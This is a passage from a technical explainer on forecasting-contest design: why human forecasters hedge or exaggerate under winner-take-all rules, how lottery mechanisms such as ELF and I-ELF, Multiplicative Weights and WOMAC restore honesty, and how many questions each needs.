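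Under these conditions, the bound on her largest misreport on any question shrinks as the standard deviation of the total grows. The standard deviation grows at most with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the bound takes at least 16 times as many questions.

A rough calculation shows what "nearly honest" can mean. Let L be her expected lead from the other questions, σ its standard deviation, p her belief and q the report she expects from her rival. Approximating the S-curve by a parabola around L gives a best report of about

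y = (p + kq)/(1 + k), where k = 2p(1 − p)L/σ².

If she is tied with her rival, k is zero and she reports her belief. If she is ahead, she moves toward his report, and if she is behind, she moves away from it. Suppose she believes the probability is 0.70, expects him to report 0.50, and the standard deviation is 4 points. She reports about 0.68 if she expects to lead by 4 points and about 0.72 if she expects to trail by 4, and a shift of 0.02 is too small to matter to anyone using the forecast.

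### Why the conditions fail when skill shows

More questions help satisfy the third condition but eventually violate the fourth. A difference in skill adds to the expected lead on every question, so this lead grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the standard deviation of the lead grows only with the square root of that number.

By MacKay's formula for comparing two forecasters, if their reports typically differ by 0.2, the standard deviation of the gap between their total scores is at most 4 points over 400 questions. Suppose it is 4, and one forecaster is better by 0.01 per question, the expected penalty for an error of ten percentage points. After 400 questions, the better forecaster's expected lead is also 4 points, and her chance of winning is 84%, already outside the range. After 1,600 questions, her expected lead grows to 16 points with a standard deviation of 8, and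 her chance of winning is 98%. By then both are on flat parts of the curve, and she has a reason to hedge, while the other forecaster has little to gain from a slightly better score.

Monroe and colleagues expect their theorem to apply where the number of questions is not too large, as in geopolitical tournaments, or where a data science leaderboard is noisy enough. The 4-point condition leaves only a narrow range of such cases. The same two forecasters in a 100-question tournament would have a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so the theorem wouldn't cover them, though they might still report almost honestly. The theorem fits best when two forecasters disagree a lot, are about equally good, and answer several hundred questions.

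### More than two entrants

With three or more good forecasters, each has to beat the best score among the others, which is usually better than any one rival's score. A forecaster who is as good as the others therefore expects to fall short of the score she needs, which gives her a reason to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues have no theorem for this case, but they conjecture that a typical contest has a group of good forecasters followed by a long tail of weaker ones, and that the good ones exaggerate. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise interpret their result to mean that the usual contest works only with a few skilled entrants.

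Adding questions weakens one result about large fields. Frongillo and colleagues showed that reports go to 0 or 1 when enough forecasters share the same belief. To guarantee that such an equilibrium exists with fixed reports, they need at least 2^(m+1) forecasters for m questions, which is 4 for one question, 2,048 for ten, and more than eight billion for 32. For smaller fields, they conjecture but do not prove that forecasters may do better with less extreme reports.

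An organiser can reduce these incentives by telling entrants less about how they are doing. Forecasters have less reason to hedge if they don't know they are far ahead, and less reason to gamble if they don't know they are far behind. Monroe and colleagues suggest limiting what leaderboards reveal for this reason, as well as the usual one of stopping entrants from learning about the hidden test data.

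If the organiser only wants to find the best forecaster, hedging may not be a problem. In the 70% example, hedging made the better forecaster more likely to win. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that the usual contest still picks one of the best forecasters with high probability in some equilibrium, and that the number of questions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants. They add that results may be worse in practice, because entrants who spend time on strategy have less time for forecasting.

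## Contest designs that restore honesty by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no rule for picking a single winner can guarantee that forecasters strictly prefer to report honestly if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine who wins. They then designed a contest, published in 2018 and in an extended version in 2023, that draws the winner by lottery and gives better odds to forecasters with better scores. Forecasters always have the best chance of winning if they report honestly, but good forecasters can lose the draw to bad ones, and in a large contest they usually do.

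### Why a deterministic rule fails

A contest is deterministic if the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner. Such a contest can't be strictly incentive-compatible. To see why, suppose there is one yes-or-no question and the rivals' reports are fixed. Any report a forecaster makes will win always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. So among any five reports, at least two win in the same cases. If she believes one of those two, she can report the other without reducing her chance of winning, so honesty isn't strictly better than every alternative.

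Adding more questions doesn't help, because there are infinitely many probabilities to report but only finitely many sets of outcomes in which a report could win. With m questions, there are 2^m combinations of outcomes and 2^(2^m) possible sets of those combinations, which is 16 sets for two questions and more than four billion for five.

The theorem allows some deterministic contests in which nobody gains by lying. One example is a contest that always gives the prize to the oldest entrant, though it gives nobody a reason to forecast well. The theorem also allows contests in which forecasters' reports stay close to their beliefs, because with many questions, two reports that win in the same cases can be almost identical. It is therefore compatible with Monroe and colleagues' finding that two evenly matched forecasters stay nearly honest.

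A lottery avoids the counting problem because a chance of winning can take any value between 0 and 1, so every report can have its own chance.

### Turning scores into chances

A forecaster who cares only about the prize tries to maximise her chance of winning it. The organiser therefore needs a lottery in which each entrant's chance of winning is a strictly proper score of her forecast, and the chances are never negative and add up to 1.

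The obvious lottery, which gives each entrant a chance of winning equal to her share of the total score, rewards misreporting. In an example from the 2018 version of Witkowski and colleagues' paper, two forecasters both believe that an event has a 90% chance, and each is scored as one minus her Brier score. If both report honestly, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one reports 80%, her share is 0.96/1.95, or 49%, when the event happens and 0.36/0.55, or 65%, when it doesn't, which raises her overall chance to 50.9%.

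The two scores add up to 1.95 when the event happens and only 0.55 when it doesn't, so a given improvement in her score matters much more in the second, unlikely case. Dividing by the total therefore works like the multipliers described earlier, and here it distorts reports toward the less likely outcome.

Dividing each forecaster's score by the total to set her chance of winning does not distort her incentives if the total is the same whatever happens. In a play-money prediction market, for example, traders may pass a fixed stock of money among themselves. Witkowski and colleagues note that if the organiser draws the winner in proportion to account balances, each trader does best by maximising her expected balance.

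For forecasting contests, Witkowski and colleagues replaced division with subtraction, an idea they took from the relative payments in Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. Those payments can sum to zero, so the forecasters finance the scheme themselves, as *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* points out. That suits people betting with each other, but a contest with one prize can't split it or collect money from the losers. Witkowski and colleagues therefore had the forecasters gain and lose chances of winning instead of money.

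They call the result the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. With n entrants and one question, each entrant's chance of the prize is

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − her rivals' average score).

The score must lie between 0 and 1, as one minus the Brier score does. The difference in brackets is then at least −1, so no chance is negative. The chances add up to 1 because the differences sum to zero. Each score is added once for the forecaster who earned it and subtracted, in equal parts, from the n − 1 others.

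The forecaster in the earlier example believes an event has a 0.8 chance, and her only rival reports 0.9. If she reports honestly and the event happens, she scores 0.96 and he scores 0.99. Her chance of the prize is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.99), or 0.485, and his is 0.515. If the event doesn't happen, she scores 0.36 and he scores 0.19, so her chance is 0.585 and his is 0.415. Since she believes the event is 80% likely, she puts her overall chance of the prize at 0.8 × 0.485 + 0.2 × 0.585, or 0.505.

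| Her report | ELF chance if the event happens | ELF chance if it doesn't | Overall ELF chance | Chance in the usual contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.485 | 0.585 | 0.505 | 0.2 |
| 0.91 | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.499 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.504 | 0.454 | 0.494 | 0.8 |
| 1.00 | 0.505 | 0.405 | 0.485 | 0.8 |

Exaggerating would have quadrupled her chance of winning the usual contest, but in ELF it always lowers her chance, by d²/n for a misreport of size d.

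Because ELF only subtracts an amount that a forecaster can't influence, honesty is best even if she thinks her rivals know more. Witkowski and colleagues stress this because some earlier schemes fail in that situation. In their example, one of four forecasters sees evidence that is right 80% of the time, and the others see evidence that is right 70% of the time. In a scheme adapted from work by Lambert and colleagues in 2008, the rivals' reports determine how much each forecaster's score counts. Those reports tend to be higher when the event happens, so the first forecaster's score counts for more when it does. If her evidence favours the event, she believes it has an 80% chance, but her best report is about 84%, even though she is the best informed of the four.

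A lottery also removes the effect of risk aversion, which led the analyst in Liu and Saona's example to distort her report. A forecaster either wins the single prize or doesn't, so anyone who wants it prefers a higher chance of winning.

ELF also works for predicting numbers if the organiser can set limits on the possible outcomes. In the earlier example with three forecasters and an outcome between 0 and 1, a forecaster gained a lot by moving from 0.5 to 0.51. In ELF with a squared-error score, the same move would lower her chance of winning by about 0.003 percentage points.

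### How weakly a single lottery favours the best

When there are several questions, ELF averages each entrant's chance of winning across them. This is equivalent to picking one question at random and running the lottery only on it. Honest reporting remains strictly best, however closely the questions are related, and the most accurate forecaster always has the highest chance of winning.

Under the lottery, adding questions doesn't make the better forecaster more likely to win. Witkowski and colleagues imagine a series of fair coin tosses on which one forecaster always reports 0.5 and another always reports 1. Over a long series, the first scores 0.75 on average and the second 0.5. The lottery therefore gives the first a 62.5% chance of winning, whether there are a hundred tosses or a million.

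Larger fields bring the entrants' chances of winning even closer together. A forecaster can beat her rivals' average score by at most 1, so her chance of winning among n entrants never exceeds 2/n. With 100 entrants, that limit is 2%, which she reaches only if her forecasts are perfect and everyone else's are as wrong as possible. A more realistic lead of 0.05 over her rivals' average gives her a 1.05% chance, compared with 1% for an average entrant.

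The penalty for misreporting shrinks as well. With 100 entrants and one question, misreporting by ten percentage points lowers a forecaster's chance of winning by 1 in 10,000, which is worth $1 if the prize is $10,000. She still strictly prefers honesty, but almost any other motive could outweigh that preference.

Sempere had noticed this tension when he proposed giving forecasters lottery tickets according to their scores. If the number of tickets hardly depends on the score, people have little reason to work on their forecasts and can copy the community median. If the number rises too steeply near the top, they have the same reason to gamble as in a contest that rewards only the top forecaster. ELF is closer to the first case, since scores have only a small effect on the chance of winning. It would also reward anyone who could enter under several names, because ten accounts with average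 forecasts would have about ten times the chance of one.

The 2/n ceiling also applies to designs other than ELF. Witkowski and colleagues trace it to the same 2008 work by Lambert and colleagues, which showed that in a broad class of betting schemes nobody can more than double her stake. An ELF entrant in effect stakes her initial 1/n chance. An organiser can avoid the ceiling by letting the chances add up to less than 1, but then sometimes nobody wins, which an organiser who has advertised a prize may not want.

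### One lottery for each question

A second design, the Independent-Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (I-ELF), makes better use of additional questions. It runs a separate ELF lottery on every question, gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, and breaks ties at random. (The 2018 version called this design ELF.) In the coin-toss example, the better forecaster has a 62.5% chance of winning each lottery, so she wins most of 25 lotteries about 90% of the time and most of 101 more than 99% of the time.

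I-ELF rewards rank without bringing back the incentive to exaggerate, because the rank depends on lottery wins. A forecaster's report on a question affects only her chance of winning that question's lottery, and winning it either helps her overall or makes no difference. Her chance of the prize therefore rises linearly with her score on that question, without the S-shaped curve that encourages exaggeration in the usual contest.

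A forecaster can't use her report to target her closest competitor, even if losing the lottery to him would hurt her most. Any chance of winning that she gains on a question comes equally from all her rivals, so the report that maximizes her chance also minimizes each of theirs.

The argument depends on the slope of that straight line, which reflects how much one more win would help her, and this in turn depends on how the other lotteries are likely to go. If the outcome of this question also gives her information about those lotteries, a win may be worth more when the event happens than when it doesn't. Her score is then multiplied by a different amount for each outcome, and honesty is no longer guaranteed to be best.

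Witkowski and colleagues therefore assume what they call belief independence. Each forecaster must believe that the outcome and her rivals' reports on one question are independent of those on the others. She can still think that her rivals are better informed than she is, or that they forecast some questions better than others.

The 2018 version by Witkowski and colleagues shows what can happen without this assumption. Suppose that many questions all have the same outcome, which is Yes with probability 0.8, and two forecasters both know this. If both report 0.8 on every question, each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one of them instead reports 1 on every question and the outcome is Yes, she has a 52% chance of winning each lottery. Given enough questions, she then almost certainly wins the most lotteries, so her chance of the prize approaches 80%.

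Exaggerating in this way takes many questions to help much, because a 52% chance is so close to even. With 101 questions, it raises the forecaster's chance only from 50% to about 52%, and with 1,001, to about 72%. Real questions are also rarely exact copies. But a geopolitical tournament might well include questions on a ceasefire, the oil price and an election that all depend on the same war. Questions can be linked even when the events are unrelated. If a forecaster uses one statistical model for all her forecasts, a surprise on one question suggests that the model may be wrong on the others too.

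Witkowski and colleagues left open whether weak links of this kind between questions cause only slight misreporting. They noted that a forecaster still has a reason to be honest on any question that isn't linked to the rest.

The questions can close at different times. Under belief independence, forecasters can see earlier outcomes and each other's earlier reports before they answer the next question. But the organiser should wait until all the forecasts are in before drawing the lotteries, because a forecaster who knew she had already lost too many lotteries to catch up would have no reason to take care over her remaining answers.

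Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, adapt the design for an organiser who must choose a forecaster to follow before every question. Forecasters want the organiser to choose them as often as possible, now or later. After each question, the organiser discards the old draws and runs new lotteries on all the questions so far. In each lottery, he picks a forecaster at random and gives her a penalty mark with a probability that rises from 50% for a perfect forecast to 75% for the worst possible one. He then follows whoever has the fewest marks. Honest reporting is strictly best at every stage, again under belief independence. Komiyama and colleagues also show that the organiser's average loss per question approaches that of the best forecaster as the number of questions grows.

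### What accuracy in the limit means

Witkowski and colleagues prove that I-ELF is "limit accurate" when the outcomes are independent. Given enough questions, it picks the best forecaster with a probability as close to 1 as desired, however many entrants there are and however small the gap between the best forecaster and the next best.

I-ELF can need many questions to reliably pick the better forecaster. In the earlier 32-question example with 70% outcomes, the informed forecaster reported honestly against a rival who always reported 0.5, and she won the usual contest 87% of the time. In I-ELF, she has a 52% chance of winning each lottery and about a 59% chance of winning the prize. She would need about 800 questions to reach 87%. I-ELF's disadvantage grows with the number of forecasters, but later designs need far fewer questions.

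The outcomes have to be independent because repeated copies of a question add no evidence about who is better. Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasters who face many questions that all have the same outcome. One always reports 0.4, the other always reports 0.6, and one of these is the true probability. The organiser effectively sees a single event, so no rule, with or without a lottery, can give the better forecaster more than a 60% chance of winning in both possible cases.

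### Could another honest contest do better?

Witkowski and colleagues show that, for two forecasters and one question, no strictly incentive-compatible contest ever gives the more accurate forecaster a higher chance of winning than ELF does, provided the contest meets three mild conditions. It has to treat entrants alike, each entrant's chance of winning has to change smoothly with the reports, and the contest always has to favour the more accurate forecaster.

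The proof shows that any honest contest that treats two entrants alike and has smooth chances of winning must take the ELF form, with some proper score between 0 and 1. An organiser can therefore change only the score. Stretching the score to widen differences would take it outside that range, and switching to a different score would sometimes favour the wrong forecaster. For example, if an event's true probability is 0.7, a report of 0.51 is slightly better than a report of 0.9 under the Brier score, but the report of 0.9 is better under the spherical score, another proper rule.

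ELF is the best possible contest of this kind, but it can still be poor at identifying talent. In the example with the 70% outcome, it has a 52% chance of picking the forecaster who knows something over the one who doesn't. The theorem doesn't show that averaging ELF chances or counting lottery wins is the best way to combine many questions.

Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no honest contest that treats entrants alike and has smooth winning chances can always favour the forecaster with the better expected log score. The same is true of any other score without a lower limit. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, one forecaster reports 0, and another reports 2%. Both are off by one percentage point, so ELF with the Brier score gives them equal chances of winning, but the first forecaster's expected log score is minus infinity. Any such contest will give some pairs like this equal chances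 or favour the forecaster with the worse expected log score.

An organiser could avoid this by accepting only forecasts between 1% and 99%, which keeps the log score finite. But then a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.2% can't report it, and the organiser has to shrink the scores to fit between 0 and 1. In the 70% example, the better forecaster's chance of winning a single lottery would fall from 52% to about 51%.

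### Use in practice

Both designs are simple enough to run in a spreadsheet, but as of August 2025, Srinivasan and colleagues knew of no meaningful competition that had used ELF, I-ELF or the randomised design that followed them. They say organisers still strongly prefer the usual contest, and that an important reason is the new designs' reliance on chance. An organiser who used ELF would often have to explain why the top-ranked entrant had not won.

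Some organisers have used other lotteries that depend on performance. Microprediction's *Prizes*, a page of rules for a contest between forecasting algorithms, describes a daily cash prize. Each contestant's weight is proportional to a power of the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold, which is a fraction of the best score. Over time, the prizes roughly follow these weights. Unlike in ELF, the weights need not be linear in the score, and the threshold depends on other contestants. The proof that honesty is best does not cover contests with either feature.

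The closest parallels are prediction markets inside companies. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examines those at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. Google gave its traders equal amounts of play money each quarter and converted their final balances into raffle tickets at a fixed rate. The prizes came to $10,000 a quarter, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. Ford ran a similar lottery for a few $100 gift certificates. Cowgill and Zitzewitz acknowledge that a trader who did poorly could win such a raffle by luck, but they point out that paying only the richest trader would have encouraged people to buy long shots, which could have distorted prices.

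At both Google and Koch, securities priced below 0.2 were slightly underpriced, and Koch's prices were closer to the actual frequencies. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had expected long shots to be more overpriced at Koch, which offered no money but publicised its most successful traders. The comparison is weak evidence about lotteries because Google also published tables of its best traders, and it opened its markets to all employees, while Koch hand-picked 58 people with relevant expertise.

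## Contest designs that need fewer questions or no lottery

I-ELF, the design that runs a separate lottery on each question, finds the best forecaster if there are enough questions. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) works out how many it needs. The paper defines accuracy as one minus the average squared gap between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities. A contest succeeds if it picks someone whose accuracy is within a chosen margin, ε, of the best entrant's.

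If everyone reported honestly in the usual contest, the number of questions the organiser needs would grow with log n, where n is the number of entrants. With I-ELF, it grows with n log n, which is still much better than the n² log n in the earlier guarantee from Witkowski and colleagues.

The extra factor of n arises because no forecaster's chance of winning a lottery can exceed 2/n. Suppose one forecaster among 100 is always certain and right, and the other 99 are always certain and wrong. In the usual contest, one question is enough to identify her. In I-ELF, she has a 2% chance of winning each lottery, and each rival has just under 1%. After 100 questions she expects two wins, but her luckiest rival typically has four. Her chance of the prize is then about 8%, and she needs roughly 2,000 questions to raise it to 90%.

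The table compares the two growth rates, using natural logarithms. It omits constants and the margin ε, so the entries show how the requirements grow, not the actual number of questions needed.

| Entrants | Usual contest with honest entrants (log n) | I-ELF (n log n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 23 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 461 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 6,908 |

Going from 10 entrants to 1,000 triples the first requirement and multiplies the second by 300. Frongillo and colleagues show that the n log n growth is unavoidable for any honest design that awards one point per question by lottery, if the design treats entrants alike and nobody can raise her own chance of a point in a way that also raises a rival's. They therefore looked for a design that is nearly honest.

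### One draw with weighted chances

Their design adds up each entrant's scores (one minus the Brier score on each question) and then holds a single draw. An entrant's chance of winning is

exp(η × her total score) / the sum of exp(η × total score) over all entrants.

The organiser chooses η, a small positive number that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If η is 0.1, a forecaster who leads her only rival by 4 points has a 60% chance of winning, and one who leads by 40 points has a 98% chance.

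This rule, called Multiplicative Weights, comes from online learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly decides which expert to follow. It belongs to a family called Follow the Regularized Leader. These algorithms choose the winning chances π₁, …, πₙ that maximise

η(π₁q₁ + … + πₙqₙ) − R(π),

where q₁, …, qₙ are the total scores. The first part favours giving all the chances to the leader. The second part, the regularizer, penalises concentrating them on a few entrants. If R(π) is the sum of π log π over all entrants, the result is the formula above.

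In an example from the paper, an event has a 50% chance of happening. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice can't win the usual contest, because either Bob or Charlie will always be closer to the outcome. If she reports 0% or 100%, her chance of winning rises to 50%. Under Multiplicative Weights with η at 0.1, her chance is 33.7% if she reports 50% and 33.1% if she reports 0% or 100%. Honesty is now better for her, but being by far the best forecaster hardly helps her on a single question.

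### Why randomness keeps reports close to beliefs

In the usual contest, a tiny improvement in a forecaster's score can decide whether she wins. The weighted draw makes her chance of winning change more gradually. It is equivalent to adding independent random noise of a particular kind to each total score and picking the highest result. With η at 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 13 points, while one question can change a forecaster's score by at most one point. Over that small a change, her chance of winning rises almost linearly with her score, which keeps her nearly honest for the same reason as in a long contest between two well-matched forecasters.

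To see how far she might still misreport, fix everything except one question. Write p for her belief, y for her report, and "slope" for how quickly her chance of winning rises with her score. Her best report satisfies

y/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p) × (slope if the event happens)/(slope if it doesn't).

If the slopes are equal, she reports p. The slopes can differ a little because the outcome affects everybody's total, but it changes each total by at most one point, so the ratio of the slopes stays between e^(−2η) and e^(2η). With η at 0.1, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 reports between 0.66 and 0.74. This holds even if she is far ahead or far behind, whereas Monroe and colleagues' result for the usual contest requires two forecasters with similar chances of winning.

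Frongillo and colleagues prove a looser guarantee for a family of rules. If η is below 1/4, any report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief is strictly dominated, meaning some other report gives her a better chance of winning whatever her rivals report. With η at 0.1, this guarantee rules out only misreports of more than 40 percentage points, while the slope calculation rules out those of more than about 5 points.

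The guarantee assumes that forecasters consider the questions independent and would not change their beliefs if they saw their rivals' reports. Komiyama and colleagues point out that this guarantee is weaker than that of Witkowski and colleagues, whose designs also work when a forecaster thinks her rivals know more than she does.

The type of noise matters too. Frongillo and colleagues get a similar guarantee by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which has fairly heavy tails. Normally distributed noise does not seem to work, at least with their method of proof, because its tails are so thin that an entrant gains more by gambling the further behind she is.

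### How many questions each design needs

The new design looks less impressive once the constants are included. The next table shows how many questions are enough, according to the proofs, for a 90% chance of picking a forecaster within 0.1 of the best accuracy. For I-ELF, it uses the constant that the proof supports, which is larger than the one in the printed theorem.

| Entrants | Usual contest with honest entrants | I-ELF | Multiplicative Weights |
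|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 920 | 83,000 | 106,000 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 1.4 million | 152,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 18 million | 198,000 |

The last column assumes that η is 0.0025, which keeps every report within one percentage point of the forecaster's belief. These are worst-case guarantees, and a contest may often succeed with far fewer questions. The slope calculation would also allow a larger η, which would cut the last column to about an eighth, or 19,000 questions for 100 entrants. That is still far more than real contests have. Kaggle's 2017 contest on the March Madness basketball tournament had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no questions. A margin of 0.1 is also very generous, since the winner can be off by about 32 percentage points on every question when the best entrant is perfect.

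In a tournament of ordinary size, the lottery gives entrants nearly equal chances of winning. Suppose there are 100 entrants and 100 questions, η is 0.1, and one forecaster beats each of the others by 0.01 per question. Her total is one point higher than theirs, which gives her a 1.1% chance of winning instead of 1%. A larger η would favour her more but would also weaken the limit on misreporting.

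Keeping η small also gives entrants less reason to spend time on strategy, according to Frongillo and colleagues. But the organiser then needs more questions.

They leave open whether an exactly honest contest could need only log n questions. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that requiring exact honesty also makes the organiser do worse when he has to choose a forecaster to follow before every question. They measure how much worse he does over T questions than if he had followed the best of N forecasters throughout. When everyone is honest, he can keep this shortfall to the order of √(T log N), and the nearly honest rule achieves this too. Their exactly honest design has a bound of order √(TN) × log T, which for 100 forecasters is nearly five times as large, ignoring constants and the log T factor.

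This is because each of their lotteries uses only one forecaster's score. Giving every forecaster a separate random penalty mark on each question would use all the scores, but it would distort the incentives. The outcome would affect how many rivals also got marks, and that number would affect whether a forecaster's own mark decided the result. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that every exactly honest design has a shortfall of at least order √(TN), but they haven't proved it.

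### WOMAC: replacing the outcome with a better estimate

Srinivasan and colleagues wanted a contest with no random draw. They argue that the incentive problem comes from noise in the outcomes. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a poor Brier score of 0.88, even though she was off by only one percentage point. If she were scored against an estimate of the event's probability instead of the outcome, and that estimate were 4%, her score would be 0.0004.

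Their design, WOMAC (Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd), builds such an estimate from the other entrants' forecasts. For each entrant and each question, the organiser does the following:

1. Set aside the entrant's own forecasts and the outcome of that question.
2. Use the remaining questions to find the combination of the other entrants' forecasts that best fits the outcomes.
3. Apply that combination to their forecasts on the question, which gives a reference probability.
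4. Give the entrant a penalty equal to the squared gap between her forecast and the reference.

The entrant with the lowest total penalty wins, so the contest is deterministic.

The combination can be a regression that gives each rival a weight, but this works well only when there are more questions than entrants. With 50 questions and 1,000 entrants, there are too many weights to estimate. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore prefer a simpler version, in which the reference is the plain average forecast of the most accurate few percent of rivals. The printed formula for this version ranks rivals on all the questions, including the one the organiser is scoring. This version needs many entrants, because with only two, each would be the other's reference and they would always tie.

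### An equilibrium that survives the impossibility theorem

The theory behind WOMAC starts with an imaginary organiser who knows the best prediction anyone could make on each question from all the available information. The organiser gives the prize to the entrant whose predictions come closest to these. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest reporting is then a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, meaning that each entrant does best by being honest if she expects everyone else to be honest.

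The theorem requires the questions to be independent and alike, and entrants' errors to be independent of each other once the truth is fixed. The errors must also be symmetric around the truth and follow the same pattern wherever the truth lies. Each forecaster must think the truth is most likely to be at her own estimate and less likely the further away it is. Normally distributed errors satisfy these conditions if nobody has a prior reason to expect one answer over another. Forecasts must also be able to take any value, so on yes-or-no questions the theorem applies to log odds.

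The proof compares two possible reports, one closer to the forecaster's belief than the other. Every possible truth that favours the closer report has a mirror image that favours the other by the same amount. The forecaster considers the first truth more likely because it is nearer to her belief. The closer report therefore always gives her a better chance of winning, so her best report is her actual belief.

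This doesn't contradict the theorem that no deterministic contest can be strictly incentive-compatible, because the two results define incentive compatibility differently. Witkowski and colleagues require honesty to be strictly best whatever the rivals report, not just in equilibrium. The WOMAC theorem requires honesty to be best only when the rivals are honest and the forecaster doesn't know their exact reports. Witkowski and colleagues' proof also relies on a finite number of outcomes, while the imaginary organiser's truth can take any value.

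If she does know a rival's report, she can still gain by misreporting, even in a contest scored against the truth. Suppose she has one rival and knows he will report 1 on a log-odds scale. After taking his report into account, she thinks the truth is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If she honestly reports 0, she wins when the truth is below 0.5, which has a 69% chance. If she reports 0.99, she wins when the truth is below 0.995, which has an 84% chance. To rely on the theorem, an organiser would therefore have to keep forecasts sealed until the contest closed.

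Besides noise in the outcomes, a shared prior estimate can also lead forecasters to exaggerate, as it does in Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest to predict a number. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that forecasters have no shared estimate because they think about each question on its own merits. But forecasters who do so often still start from the same news reports, polls or betting odds.

### Tests on past tournaments

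A second theorem shows that a less noisy reference makes the best forecaster more likely to win. The proof assumes that all entrants share the same reference and that its errors are independent of the entrants' errors. WOMAC builds a slightly different reference for each entrant from her rivals' forecasts, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover WOMAC.

Srinivasan and colleagues therefore tested WOMAC on two sets of past forecasts. One came from a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, with 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions. The other came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a US intelligence research programme. They kept 58 of its questions and the 304 forecasters who had answered at least half of them, and filled in each missing forecast with the average outcome.

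They scored everyone on a random set of 5 to 40 questions, once with WOMAC and once in the usual way, and checked how well each score predicted the forecasters' Brier scores on 10 other questions. They repeated this 150 times for each number of questions. WOMAC scores correlated more strongly with Brier scores on the other 10 questions in both datasets, though the gain was smaller in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In the Astral Codex Ten data, the gain shrank as the number of questions grew.

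Averaging roughly the top 5% of forecasters fitted the outcomes best, but the exact cutoff made little difference to how well the scores predicted performance. Having 100 entrants in the field instead of all 1,683 also made little difference.

These results are good evidence that WOMAC measures skill more efficiently across a whole field. They are weaker evidence that it picks the right winner, because a correlation over hundreds of people can improve without changing the order of the top few. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition data, filling the gaps may have made the scores depend partly on how many questions a person had skipped. As the paper acknowledges, old forecasts can't show whether people would report more honestly under WOMAC, because they made those forecasts under different rules.

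### How a WOMAC entrant might misreport

Srinivasan and colleagues have not proved that forecasters will report honestly in the version they recommend. One difficulty is that a good forecaster's reports can affect her rivals' references. With 100 entrants and a 5% cutoff, about five people make up each reference, so a top forecaster has a weight of about one fifth in her closest rivals' references.

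Suppose her honest report on a question matches her reference, and her main rival's report is 0.1 below his own reference. If she raises her report by 0.02, her penalty grows by 0.0004. His reference rises by 0.004, so his penalty grows by about 0.0008. She gains only about 0.0004 on him, and she would have to guess which side of his reference he was on. But as in the usual contest, a small misreport adds almost nothing to her own penalty.

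Another difficulty is that an entrant minimises her expected penalty by reporting what she expects the reference to be. That matches her belief only if she expects the best of her rivals to agree with her on average. In the earlier example, where an event starts at even odds and each forecaster has some private evidence, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects her rivals' average to be about 0.57, because they haven't seen her evidence. She therefore moves her report toward 0.57. If all her rivals adjust their reports in the same way, the average she expects drops to 0.52, and further rounds of this reasoning push it toward 0.5.

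In response to the worry that WOMAC could become a game of predicting other people's predictions, Srinivasan and colleagues say that the most accurate entrants determine the reference, so weak forecasters have little influence on it. This helps if a group of good forecasters stays honest, because they will rank highest and stop the slide toward 0.5. But a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 would still expect the group's average to be about 0.57. A fitted combination could correct for this by stretching the average away from 0.5. In this example, though, a large crowd's combined evidence would reveal the outcome almost perfectly, so the stretched reference would be close to 0 or 1 and the organiser would in effect be scoring against outcomes again.

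Choosing accurate rivals doesn't remove errors that they all share. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, but the best forecasters have all relied on the same misleading poll and their forecasts average 30%. Under WOMAC, someone who reports 60% gets a penalty of 0.09, while someone who copies the others gets none. In the usual contest, the first forecaster would have an expected Brier score of 0.24, which is 0.09 better than the copier's 0.33.

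Even if the event happens, that doesn't help her on this question, because step 4 never compares her forecast with the outcome. A regression might correct an error that the other entrants make on many questions, but not a mistake about a single poll. WOMAC is therefore risky for an organiser who hopes to find people who know something the other good forecasters have missed.

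## Simulations of luck: how often the top-ranked forecaster is the best

Even if every entrant in a forecasting contest ignores the prize and reports exactly what she believes, the most accurate forecaster may not get the best total score, because luck accounts for part of the difference between any two totals. In one of Aldous's simulations of honest contests, the most accurate of 300 forecasters never won.

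### Skill and luck in a Brier total

The expected Brier score, worked out earlier for one question, adds up over a whole contest. With p for each question's true probability and q for a forecaster's report, her expected total is

Σ p(1 − p) + Σ (q − p)².

The first sum, which Aldous calls irreducible randomness, is the same for everyone. The second sum equals nσ², where n is the number of questions and σ is the forecaster's typical (root-mean-square) error. An error of ten percentage points therefore adds one point to a forecaster's total over 100 questions.

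Her actual total also includes luck. MacKay splits the score on each question into three parts, which look like this when lower scores are better and x is the outcome:

(x − q)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2q)(x − p) + (q − p)².

He calls the middle term the exposure and the last term the penalty. The exposure averages zero, but on a single question it is usually much larger than the penalty. If an event has a 50% chance and she reports 60%, the exposure adds or subtracts 0.1, while the penalty is only 0.01.

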